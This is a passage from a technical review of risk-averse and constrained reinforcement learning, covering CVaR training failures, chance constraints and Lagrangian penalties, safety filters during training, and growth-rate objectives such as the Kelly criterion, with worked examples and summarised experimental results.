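The discarded runs may be the ones from which the agent could learn to avoid danger. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. A longer path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During training the agent took the long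 path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these was among the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that path.

Learning can also stop completely. The method weights each run it keeps by how far its return falls below the estimated VaR, so if all the worst runs have the same return, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. In the maze, most of the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the target and scored −32. Ruin can easily have the same effect. If a ruined run has a return of zero and an untrained agent is ruined 30% of the time, the worst 5% of runs all score zero, and the agent gets no signal that the 70% of runs that avoided ruin did better.

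A larger batch of runs doesn't help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of runs shares the lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most

n × exp[−2N(β − α)²]

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in 10 million.

CeSoR changes CVaR training in two ways. It starts at α = 1, so that the agent learns from all its runs, and gradually lowers α to the target. It also samples dangerous conditions more often, such as episodes in which the guard imposes a large penalty. In the maze, the agent needed both changes. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short path, and with only the extra sampling, it still failed to learn from its successful runs.

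The second task was a driving game in which the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and had none of the rare collisions of the agent trained on expected return. The standard CVaR method did worse than that agent even on CVaR. In a third task, allocating computer servers, the standard method kept eight running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand surged. CeSoR's main limitation is that the designer has to control the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but often not outside one.

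### Learning from all the runs

Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return at a value C. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the best policy, any policy that maximizes the average capped return also maximizes CVaR. This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which returns above the threshold all count the same. Successful runs still contribute to learning because their capped returns are higher than those of runs that fell short of the cap. The right cap isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent runs and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum.

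One experiment with return capping comes close to testing whether CVaR prevents ruin. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximizes the expected return but leaves the agent with nothing 74% of the time. At α = 0.2, return capping achieved a higher CVaR than both the standard method, which learned to bet almost nothing, and CVaR-PPO, which combines the selection of bad runs with a newer learning algorithm.

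In a harder version of the maze, with no limit on the penalty for steps, Mead and colleagues trained each method six times. Return capping learned the long path every time. CVaR-PPO learned it twice, learned the short path once and failed to reach the target in the other three runs. The standard method never reached the target. Return capping's results depended heavily on the minimum cap. When the minimum was set to the VaR of the best policy, as the theory recommends, agents settled for the short path. A much lower minimum worked better.

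*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) combines the standard CVaR update with updates for VaR at randomly chosen levels below α. The objective remains the same because CVaR is the average of VaR over all those levels. VaR has its own version of the Bellman equation, which lets an agent learn from all its data, so successful runs now affect learning.

They compared their method with the standard method, return capping, and two others, using ten training runs per method and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze at α = 0.1, their agents quickly learned the safe path, while return capping did so in only some of its runs. In a simulated lunar landing at α = 0.2, the right side of the landing area gave a random bonus or penalty averaging zero, and only their agents came close to always landing on the left. Their agents also achieved high returns in a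 pole-balancing task while staying out of a region with noisy rewards.

These agents don't track their totals, so they may not be able to reach the best static policy. Luo and Delage also leave open whether the VaR updates always converge. Their tests, like the robot tests of Granados and Pacheco, involve noisy rewards rather than ruin.

*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) addresses problems where the only decision is when to stop. Its algorithm also learns from the rewards the agent would have received by stopping at other times, even if the actual reward was too high to count toward CVaR.

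### Mixing CVaR with the mean

A different remedy is to give the better outcomes some weight in the objective itself. Spectral risk measures can do this by taking a weighted average of returns, with weights that never increase from the worst return to the best. CVaR is the special case that weights the worst α fraction of returns equally and gives the rest zero weight. Another simple case is half the mean plus half the CVaR.

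Moghimi and Ku developed an algorithm for static spectral measures that estimates the whole distribution of returns and tracks the total so far. They tested it on trading an asset whose price tends to revert to its average, and on a lunar landing with random wind. The table gives average results over several training runs. "CVaR at each step" means choosing the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR, a common shortcut that optimizes neither the static nor the nested measure.

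| Training objective | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR at 0.2 | Landing: mean | Landing: CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Static CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| CVaR at each step, 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In trading, the mixture gave a compromise between the mean and CVaR. In the landing task, it had a better CVaR than the agent trained on CVaR alone. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to the CVaR-only agent's blindness to success. The standard deviations across training runs were 15 to 32 points for the last column, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

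Adding the mean also distinguishes between policies with the same CVaR. If survivors earn 100 points and ruined runs earn nothing, an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.05 is 47 points for a policy with a 6% chance of ruin and 20 for one with a 60% chance.

But adding the mean to the objective can bring back much of the risk. In the 100-step task, an agent that optimizes CVaR at α = 0.05 gambles on its last four steps and has a 4% chance of ruin. With the equal mixture of CVaR and the mean, it gambles on its last 41 steps and has a 34% chance of ruin. Once the chance of ruin exceeds 5%, starting to gamble one step earlier lowers CVaR by only 1 point, however many more runs it ruins. It raises the mean by more than 1 point until the chance of ruin reaches a third.

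## Can a constraint keep the probability of failure low?

A designer can also leave the objective unchanged and limit the probability of ruin separately. The agent then maximizes expected return among the policies that stay within the limit. This keeps ruin rare, but only over the period the limit covers, and only after the agent has learned to meet it.

### Ruin as a separate cost

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost c(s, a) to an ordinary MDP. The costs in a run add up to a total C, just as the rewards add up to the return R, and the agent's problem is to

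maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the limit. The cost can be anything the designer wants to ration, such as fuel or collisions. Geibel and Wysotzki show how to choose it so that E[C] is the probability of ruin. The agent pays a cost of 1 when it fails and 0 at all other times. A failure ends the run, so the agent can pay only once, and C is 1 in a run that ends in ruin and 0 in any other. Therefore

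E[C] = 1 × P(ruin) + 0 × P(no ruin) = P(ruin)

This holds only if the cost is undiscounted, though the rewards may still be discounted.

Their main experiment shows why keeping the two numbers separate can help. A controller sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The inflow is random, and the level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 time steps. The reward depends only on how close the outflow is to its ideal value of 0.8, so a controller that always chooses 0.8 gets a perfect return in every run, even if the tank overflows. No utility function or risk level applied to that return could make the controller more careful. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier algorithm with adjustable risk aversion, and adjusting it made no difference.

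A tank controller trained with a separate 10% limit on the probability of leaving the permitted range had a squared deviation of 0.020 from the ideal outflow, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. The improvement came from reacting to the level in the tank. Restricting the controller to a schedule fixed in advance, like that of the earlier method, raised the deviation to 0.062.

Geibel and Wysotzki limit the probability of failure from every starting state of interest, not just the average over those states. A 5% limit on the average would allow a policy that fails half the time from one starting state in ten and never from the others.

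### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to combine the return and the cost into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of points of reward deducted for each unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the agent only has to maximize E[R − λC], which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of λ for ruin. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of the popularity of CMDPs to this link, which requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor.

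Unlike a fixed failure penalty, λ is set by the algorithm. After each batch of runs, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

where η is a step size. The price of ruin rises while ruin is too frequent and falls when the agent is more careful than it has to be.

In the 100-step version of the two-action task, the best policy for each λ again plays safe first and gambles at the end:

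| λ | Steps on which it gambles | Chance of ruin | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 100 | 63% | 190 |
| 101 | last 69 | 50% | 181 |
| 150 | last 41 | 34% | 160 |
| 180 | last 19 | 17% | 133 |
| 190 | last 10 | 10% | 119 |
| 195 | last 5 | 4.9% | 109.7 |
| Above 200 | none | 0% | 100 |

Suppose the designer caps ruin at 5%. The agent can then take five risky steps at the end, which gives a 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9% chance of ruin and an average return of

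95 + 300 × (1 − 0.99^5) ≈ 109.7

A sixth risky step would raise the chance of ruin to 5.9%, which is over the limit. The agent can therefore earn about 110 points under the limit, compared with 190 without it and about 100 if it always plays safe.

A penalty of 180 instead of 195 would more than triple the chance of ruin, so a designer who had to guess the penalty could easily miss the target. If the hazard were one in 1,000, the same 5% limit would allow 51 risky steps, and λ would have to settle near 1,950. The designer doesn't need to know the hazard or λ, but the algorithm needs enough runs to measure how often ruin happens.

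The five-step schedule leaves a little of the 5% unused. To use the rest, the agent can also gamble on the sixth-to-last step with a probability of about 10%, which raises the average return to 109.9. In a CMDP the best policy may have to randomize like this, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't. Geibel and Wysotzki still consider only policies that don't randomize, because they want the agent to behave predictably.

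Their algorithm maximizes ξ times the value, minus the risk, which amounts to a failure penalty of 1/ξ. It starts at ξ = 0, where the only objective is to avoid failure, and increases ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. They tested it with a risk limit of 13% on a 6-by-6 grid where the agent's moves went astray 21% of the time. The policy that ignored risk exceeded the limit from two starting squares, while the final policy exceeded it from none.

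### Which constraints bound ruin

Many different requirements are called safety constraints, and some of them allow ruin to be very likely. Wachi and colleagues sort the common ones by what they limit and whether the limit applies on average or with certainty. The table applies the main types to the 100-step task, using 0.05 wherever a type needs a limit.

| Type of constraint | Requirement in the task | Risky steps allowed | Chance of ruin |
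|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Probability of ruin in the run at most 0.05 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Expected cumulative cost, 1 per step spent ruined | Average total at most 0.05 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Expected cumulative cost, 1 paid once, discounted at γ = 0.99 | Average total at most 0.05 | 13 | 12% |
| Expected cost per step | Probability of ruin on each step at most 0.05 | 100 | 63% |
| Almost-sure constraint | No ruin in any run | 0 | 0% |

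A chance constraint limits the probability of ruin directly. Wachi and colleagues describe it as hard to optimize, and note that most work approximates it or makes extra assumptions. If failure is absorbing, though, Geibel and Wysotzki's one-off cost turns the chance constraint into an ordinary cumulative constraint. If the agent can leave unsafe states, the same conversion works once the state includes a flag for whether the agent has ever entered one.

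A common approximation counts every step the agent spends in an unsafe state and limits the expected count. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected count, so limiting that count to 0.05 also limits the probability to 0.05. This is stricter than necessary in the two-action task, because an agent ruined three steps before the end adds three or four to the count instead of one.

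The bound is useless when the limit on average cost is larger than 1, as it usually is for costs such as collisions. An average of 25 collisions per run could mean 25 in every run, or 1,000 in one run out of 40. A limit on CVaR, here the average cost in the worst fraction α of runs, distinguishes the two. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 25 in the first case and 500 in the second. Limiting CVaR makes less difference for a one-off cost of 1, because the CVaR is then P(ruin)/α, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting it to 0.5 at α = 0.1 is the same as limiting the probability of ruin to 5%.

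Wachi and colleagues also mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance. Such a limit wouldn't have helped with the tank, because the return of the controller that ignores the level has no variance.

Limiting the probability of ruin at each step bounds the probability of ruin over the whole run only by the sum of the limits. Over 100 steps that sum can be far above 1, which makes the bound uninformative. An almost-sure constraint requires the probability of ruin to be zero, but an agent can satisfy it only if some policy achieves that.

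Discounting the cost weakens a constraint because late failures then count for less. In the 100-step task, an agent with a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost can gamble on its last 13 steps. The endless version is worse. If the agent plays safe for 230 steps and then gambles forever, its ruin is certain, but the expected discounted cost is

0.99^230 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.0498

This policy satisfies the 5% limit, and no policy within that limit has a noticeably higher discounted return. Even an almost-sure constraint can fail in this way. If the discounted cost must stay below 0.05 in every run, the constraint still permits a failure after 299 steps, because discounting reduces the cost of that failure to less than 0.05.

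Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting can weaken the constraint. They lower the limit in proportion to the discounted length of the run, but with γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, a nominal limit of 5% still guarantees only that the probability of failure is below 8.6%. Over 500 steps, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Tightening the limit further restores the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious than necessary if failures tend to come early.

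Researchers have practical reasons to discount costs anyway. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their algorithm may oscillate between policies if it discounts rewards but not risk. As a compromise, the algorithm keeps two estimates of the risk. It learns with the discounted estimate and uses the undiscounted one to check whether the risk is within the limit.

### The period a limit covers

The 5% limit in the example, like CVaR's risk level α, applies to a single run of 100 steps. Suppose the same machine has to complete 100 such runs, and ruin in any of them is final. If it takes five risky steps in each run, every run satisfies the constraint, and each run it begins has a higher expected total than an always-safe run. But its probability of ruin over all 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and its average total is about 2,220 points, against 10,000 for always-safe.

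To keep the probability of ruin below 5% over the whole series, the designer would have to limit it to about 0.05% per run, or treat all 10,000 steps as a single run. The machine could then take five risky steps in total, for an average gain of about 10 points over the always-safe policy. So small a gain hardly justifies the work of estimating the hazard.

Training episodes for robots are often short, so a limit on the probability of failure per episode can still permit frequent failures. Mestres and colleagues trained robots in 10-second episodes. At that length, a 5% limit per episode would permit a failure about every three minutes.

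Renewing the limit too often causes the same problem within a single run. In the endless version with γ = 0.99, suppose the reward is discounted but the 5% limit on ruin is not. The agent's best plan is to gamble on its first five steps, while the extra reward is worth most, and play safe from then on. If it replans after every step with a fresh 5% limit, it is always at the start of such a plan, so it gambles on every step until it is ruined.

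*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by updating the limit as the agent uses it up. In the paper's example, the limit is 60% and the agent takes an action that fails half the time. If r is the risk from its later actions, the total risk is 0.5 + 0.5r, so an agent that survives must keep r below 20%. In the two-action task, an agent that survives one gamble has (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 4.0% left. After five gambles it has about 0.1% left, which is too little for another.

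Brázdil and colleagues' planner searches ahead through possible futures, using estimates of payoff and risk learned from earlier episodes. At each step, it solves a linear program to find the action probabilities that give the highest payoff within the remaining risk limit. They tested it in mazes where a robot collects gold, loses points for each move, and may be destroyed if it enters a trap. They ran 1,000 test episodes for each setting.

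| Maze | Limit on failure | Average payoff | Episodes ending in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states | 0% | 40.0 | 0% |
| 20 states | 10% | 46.8 | 9.4% |
| 20 states | 25% | 52.4 | 19.6% |
| 6.5 million states | 0% | 1,270 | 0% |
| 6.5 million states | 10% | 1,311 | 6.2% |
| 6.5 million states | None | 1,276 | 11.0% |

In the small maze, a looser limit gave a higher payoff. In the large one, the planner did better with a 10% limit than with none, probably because the limit kept it from searching many unpromising paths. A limit of zero can lead to odd behavior. In one maze, the robot can't move directly towards the gold without a chance of slipping into the trap. With some tuning, the planner found the risk-free policy, which is to drive in circles until a random slip moves the robot past the trap.

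A planner can apply the limit only to its own estimate of the risk. In a third maze, the new planner failed in 0.1% of its episodes, while an older planner with the same 10% limit failed in 65% because it was too slow to find a good plan in the time allowed.

### When no policy meets the limit

Sometimes even the least risky policy exceeds the limit on risk. In a harder version of the tank problem, the controller also had to keep the concentrations of two substances within bounds, and the lowest risk that Geibel and Wysotzki achieved was 6.2%. Their controller could not have met a limit of 5%. Their algorithm learns the least risky policy first, so this shows up before the algorithm starts accepting more risk to improve performance.

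A Lagrangian algorithm does not warn the designer when no policy can meet the limit. If the lowest possible risk is 6.2% and the limit is 5%, every update adds at least 0.012η to the multiplier λ, where η is the step size, so λ grows without bound. As it grows, the reward matters less relative to the penalty on risk, and in principle the agent moves towards the least risky policy. But the designer may see only a training run that never settles.

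In Brázdil and colleagues' formulation of the problem, if no policy meets the risk limit, the agent should choose the policy with the highest payoff among those with the lowest risk. Suppose an agent with a 5% limit must choose between a policy with a 6% chance of ruin and one with a 60% chance. CVaR at α = 0.05 is the same for both, but this fallback rule selects the first.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) uses two controllers instead of a limit. Over a long run of n steps, the probability of never leaving the safe states scales roughly as Λ^n, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between those states. In the two-action task, Λ is 1 for always choosing the safe action and 0.99 for always choosing the risky one. An "emergency" controller chooses its actions to maximize Λ,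 assuming that a "regular" controller takes the most dangerous actions it can. The regular controller then minimizes the average running cost.

This method always gives an answer, but the protection depends entirely on the emergency controller. The regular controller calculates its costs as if the system were certain to survive. In the two-action task, with no emergency action to prevent ruin, it would count the 3 points and ignore the hazard. Lin and colleagues prove that the final policy never fails if every safe state has an emergency action that prevents failure whatever the regular controller does. They add that the guarantee doesn't cover exploration, or policies after only a finite amount of training. As they describe the algorithm, each training episode runs until the system leaves the safe states.

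### Failures before the agent meets the limit

A multiplier λ that starts at zero can rise only if the agent breaks the limit. Each update adds η times the excess of the measured cost over the limit, so the excesses must add up to λ's final value divided by η. In the two-action task, λ has to reach about 195. With η = 10, the excesses add up to 19.5. If each update uses 100 runs, about 1,950 more runs end in ruin than a 5% limit would allow, even if the agent immediately finds the best policy for each λ. With η = 1,000, the total is much smaller, but λ overshoots, and the agent swings between never gambling and gambling on up to about 40 steps.

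In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overshoot in simulated robot tasks. A policy incurs costs for events such as touching hazards or exceeding a speed limit, and it counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually ten times. The basic method is PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that ignores costs.

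| Method | How it treats costs | Share of tasks where the final policy was safe | Tasks with the best safe return, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is broken | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 83% | 6 |

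PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most reliably but usually earned less than other safe policies. These figures describe only the final policies, but Tomilin and colleagues also followed four of the methods through training on the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods ended below the cost limit, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. In two navigation tasks, all four noticeably exceeded the limit because the agent first had to discover which behavior was unsafe. A version of PPO-Lagrangian with a more responsive rule for updating the multiplier overshot less.

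If these costs stood for ruin, the agents would not have survived to learn the policies that Tomilin and colleagues evaluated.

Mestres and colleagues try to keep the agent within the limit at every update. Their algorithm computes the change to the policy that would raise the return fastest, then chooses the nearest change that should keep the cost below the limit. They prove that if the first policy is safe, later ones are likely to exceed the limit only by an amount that depends on errors in the estimates. For 1,000 updates at 90% confidence, keeping the error in the measured risk to one percentage point takes about 212,000 runs per update by their formula, and estimating the direction of change takes more still. This kind of guarantee limits the rate of failure during training but not the number of failures, so at a risk of exactly 5%, about 10,600 of the 212,000 runs would end in failure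 without breaking the limit.

Their experiments didn't meet these conditions, and the estimates they used are known to be biased. They trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, all in simulation, and then ran the policies on real machines without further training. Constraining the probability of failure directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they used a cumulative cost that also rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region. In the squatting task, over five training runs, their method broke the height limit less often than PPO-Lagrangian, with similar returns, and had both fewer violations and higher returns than CPO. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty weight again varied greatly from task to task.

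A more direct way to prevent failures during learning is to check each action before the agent takes it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model learned from data. Seven neural networks predict the next state, and the algorithm treats the model as unreliable where they disagree. It trains a safety filter entirely in simulated runs of this model. The filter earns 1 point for each step on which the agent stays safe and within the reliable region, and loses 100 points when the agent leaves. In the real task, the filter replaces any action it rules out with the nearest one it permits. New data enlarge the reliable region, so the next version of the filter can permit more actions.

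Eisele and colleagues tested the method, called Dyna-SAuR, on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart balancing a pole must reach a position near the end of its track, and in the other, a two-legged robot must walk without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than the other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, and no more than one per run on the cart task. Its returns were the best of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walking task. A similar model-based method with no safety filter had higher returns on both tasks.

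The counts leave out an initial phase of data collection. The first model needs 30,000 steps of data on the cart task and 4 million on the walking task, which Eisele and colleagues collected without any safety constraint. They used a controller that could already keep the cart or robot balanced, added noise to its actions and replaced every second action with a random one. Data from any other source would also work, as long as it covered enough different actions. For a machine that can't be repaired, someone would have to obtain the data without destroying the machine.

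## Do growth-rate objectives avoid ruin?

An operator with a single machine may care less about the average over many hypothetical runs than about how that machine performs over the long term. Growth-rate objectives rank policies by how fast one run's total grows in the long term. Whether they prevent ruin depends on how the total builds up. When gains and losses compound, the appropriate growth rate rules out betting everything. When rewards add up, the long-run average reward rules out any repeated hazard, as long as some policy has no hazard. Each measure can rank policies badly in the other case.

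### Averages over runs and averages over time

Suppose many agents follow the same policy. The ensemble average at step t is the average of their rewards on that step. The time average follows a single agent through an endless run:

lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1})/T as T → ∞

Rewards are ergodic if their ensemble average and time average agree at every step and in almost every run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial by Baumann and colleagues, also defines a weaker property, asymptotic ergodicity, which only requires the ensemble average to approach the time average as t grows. The tutorial proves that a policy has this property if it leads to the same set of recurring states from every starting state and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period.

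In the endless two-action task, every always-risky agent earns 3 on the first step. By step 101, the ensemble average has fallen to about 1.1 because most of the agents are in the ruined state. Every run eventually enters that state, so its total reward is finite and its time average over endless steps is 0. The rewards are therefore not strictly ergodic, but they are asymptotically ergodic because all runs end in the ruined state.

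Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity. They also list rewards that depend on earlier rewards, and these can ruin almost every agent even when the environment has no absorbing state.

### A coin toss that almost everyone loses

A fair coin toss that raises wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails increases average wealth by 5% a round. But a long run contains about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Typical wealth therefore falls by about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. The average grows only because a shrinking minority of players wins enough to outweigh the other players' losses.

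Now let the agent stake a fraction F of its wealth on each toss. Its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F a round, so an agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything. The typical growth rate is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth:

g(F) = ½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

The derivative is zero when 0.1 = 0.4F, so the best stake is a quarter of the agent's wealth. This is the Kelly criterion, from the 1956 paper on the gambler with the telegraph line.

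| Stake F | Growth of average wealth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | about 5,400 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.6% | about 49,800 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% | about 10⁻²¹ |

Maximizing expected log wealth also rules out going broke, because log 0 is minus infinity and no possible gain can make up for it. In the 60% betting game, the optimal stake is one fifth of wealth instead of all of it. A penalty for bankruptcy would still allow a stake of 99.9%, but this objective rules that out too, because such a stake shrinks typical wealth by about 90% a round and so makes expected log wealth very low.

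Large losses short of zero remain common. When the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth on each coin toss, the average of 1/wealth stays constant from round to round, since ½(1/1.125) + ½(1/0.9) = 1. The agent therefore has a 45% to 50% chance of its wealth falling to half its starting value or less at some point. If a lender closes the account at that level, almost half of these agents are ruined. A designer who knows about such a floor can instead take the logarithm of the wealth above it, so that reaching the floor counts as minus infinity.

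### Learning which transformation to use

The logarithm works here because it turns compounding into addition. Each toss changes log wealth by an amount that doesn't depend on how rich the agent is, so the changes are ergodic. Maximizing their expected value therefore also maximizes the long-run growth of a single run. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) derive such transformations from known dynamics and suggest that the utility functions of economics can be understood in the same way.

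A reinforcement learner usually doesn't know the dynamics. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate the transformation from data. They look for a function h of the accumulated return R whose changes have a constant average and a constant spread:

h(R_{t+1}) − h(R_t) = μ + σv_t

where v_t is random noise. Constant spread is the easier property to aim for, and a standard formula from statistics gives a function that approximately achieves it:

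h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), integrated up to x

Here v(u) is the variance of the next change in the return when the return is currently u. In the coin toss with everything at stake, the next change is either 0.5u or −0.4u, so the typical size of a change is proportional to u. The integral of 1/u is log u, so the formula recovers the logarithm.

To estimate v(u), the algorithm records a run and plots the logarithm of each squared change against the return at that point. It then fits a smooth curve by LOESS, which makes a separate local fit around each point. Using logarithms ensures that the estimated variance is positive, as the square root in the formula requires. The algorithm uses the squared change in place of the variance because the average change may also vary with u. Baumann and colleagues show that the squared change and the variance are approximately proportional if a suitable transformation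 exists.

They tested this on the coin toss using PPO with its default settings. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes and then played 100 games of 1,000 rounds, starting from 100. The last row below is a calculation for comparison.

| What the agent learned from | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Changes in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
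| Changes in the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| Exact stake of 0.25 | about 49,800 | about 25 million |

The agent trained on ordinary rewards was less reckless than theory predicts. Its median wealth matched what a constant stake of about 69% would give, whereas staking everything would leave a median of about 10⁻²¹. The agent also did well on mean wealth, which ordinary rewards train it to maximize. When Baumann and colleagues played its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010, more than the agent trained on log wealth had averaged. The earlier mean was lower because it came from only a hundred games, too few to include the rare fortunes.

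The learned transformation did better than the logarithm in this experiment, but that doesn't make it a better objective. Both results for the agent trained on log wealth match a constant stake of about 10%, so PPO probably did not reach the best policy. Baumann and colleagues note that the numbers vary between training runs, and that agents with transformed rewards sometimes get stuck staking nothing.

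Agents trained with risk-averse exponential utility always learned to stake nothing, which kept their 100 points intact but forfeited all growth. This is because, in theory, such an agent should stake about 0.25/β regardless of its wealth, so with β = 1 it would risk only a quarter of a point out of its 100 and couldn't benefit from compounding. Baumann and colleagues ran into numerical problems with the risk-seeking version because the algorithm exponentiated returns that were already growing exponentially.

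They argue that an exponential transformation suits returns that grow quickly at first and then ever more slowly, like the logarithm of time. The returns of a robot arm reaching for a target can grow this way, since the arm covers most of the distance early and then makes small corrections.

### Results on simulated machines

Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two standard control tasks, with five training runs each. They combined it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that records a whole episode before it updates the policy. To test robustness, they changed the machine between training and testing.

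In cart-pole, the researchers doubled the length of the pole and extended the episodes from 100 to 200 steps. The agent with the transformation came slightly closer to the maximum score of 200 than the standard agent did. In reacher, an arm with two links has to bring its tip to a target. After the researchers made one link 50% longer, the agent with the transformation still succeeded, while the standard agent's return fell close to the minimum.

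The cart-pole result is hard to interpret. The agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, so the return rises by the same amount each time and the formula for h gives a straight line, which leaves the objective unchanged. The improvement may come from another feature of the algorithm or from chance.

The method has the same weakness in the two-action task. An always-risky agent earns exactly 3 on every step before ruin, so the estimated transformation is again a straight line, and the agent keeps maximizing expected return. After ruin the changes are zero, so their logarithm is undefined. The method can detect stakes that grow with the return, but not the possibility that rewards will suddenly stop.

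It also needs a complete record of returns before each update, which rules out many algorithms that learn step by step. The transformation h depends only on the accumulated return, but in a more complicated task the right transformation might also depend on the state. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### A geometric mean in the objective

A different approach is to add an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, have the agent maximize

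(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × time-average growth rate

where λ is between 0 and 1. When gains and losses compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the typical growth rate. In the coin toss, the factors 1.5 and 0.6 have an ordinary mean of 1.05 but a geometric mean of 0.949.

Most tasks don't supply growth factors, and rewards can be negative, in which case their sum may have no real Nth root. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up N consecutive rewards, take the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, and restore the sign. The agent learns from both this number and the ordinary rewards, using a version of Q-learning that looks N steps ahead.

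In a simulated lunar landing with N = 2, every tested version with λ above zero outperformed the same algorithm without the growth term. In cart-pole with N = 5, most values of λ helped. Median and mean returns rose in both tasks. Baumann and colleagues report in their tutorial that with λ = 1 the method learns a winning strategy for the coin toss. The designer has to tune both λ and N, and so far the method works only with a limited set of actions.

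The theory behind the method assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which excludes ruin. One can still apply the estimate to the two-action task. With N = 5, five safe rewards give 5^(1/5) ≈ 1.38, and five risky ones give 15^(1/5) ≈ 1.72, so the root reduces a threefold advantage to 25%. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, always-safe is worth 1.38 and always-risky about 0.88, so the agent prefers always-safe. Shrinking the extra reward makes the agent less willing to take risks, but it still prefers always-risky if the hazard falls below about 1 in 400.

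### Training over repeated rounds

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, leave the rewards alone and change the training episodes. In their first task, a safe action multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. The two actions give equal expected wealth when

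0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2, or p ≈ 0.53

and equal typical growth when

p log 0.5 + (1 − p) log 2 = log 1.2, or p ≈ 0.37

Between these two values of p, the risky action has higher average growth but lower typical growth. At p = 0.45, for example, it multiplies average wealth by 1.325 per round and typical wealth by 1.07.

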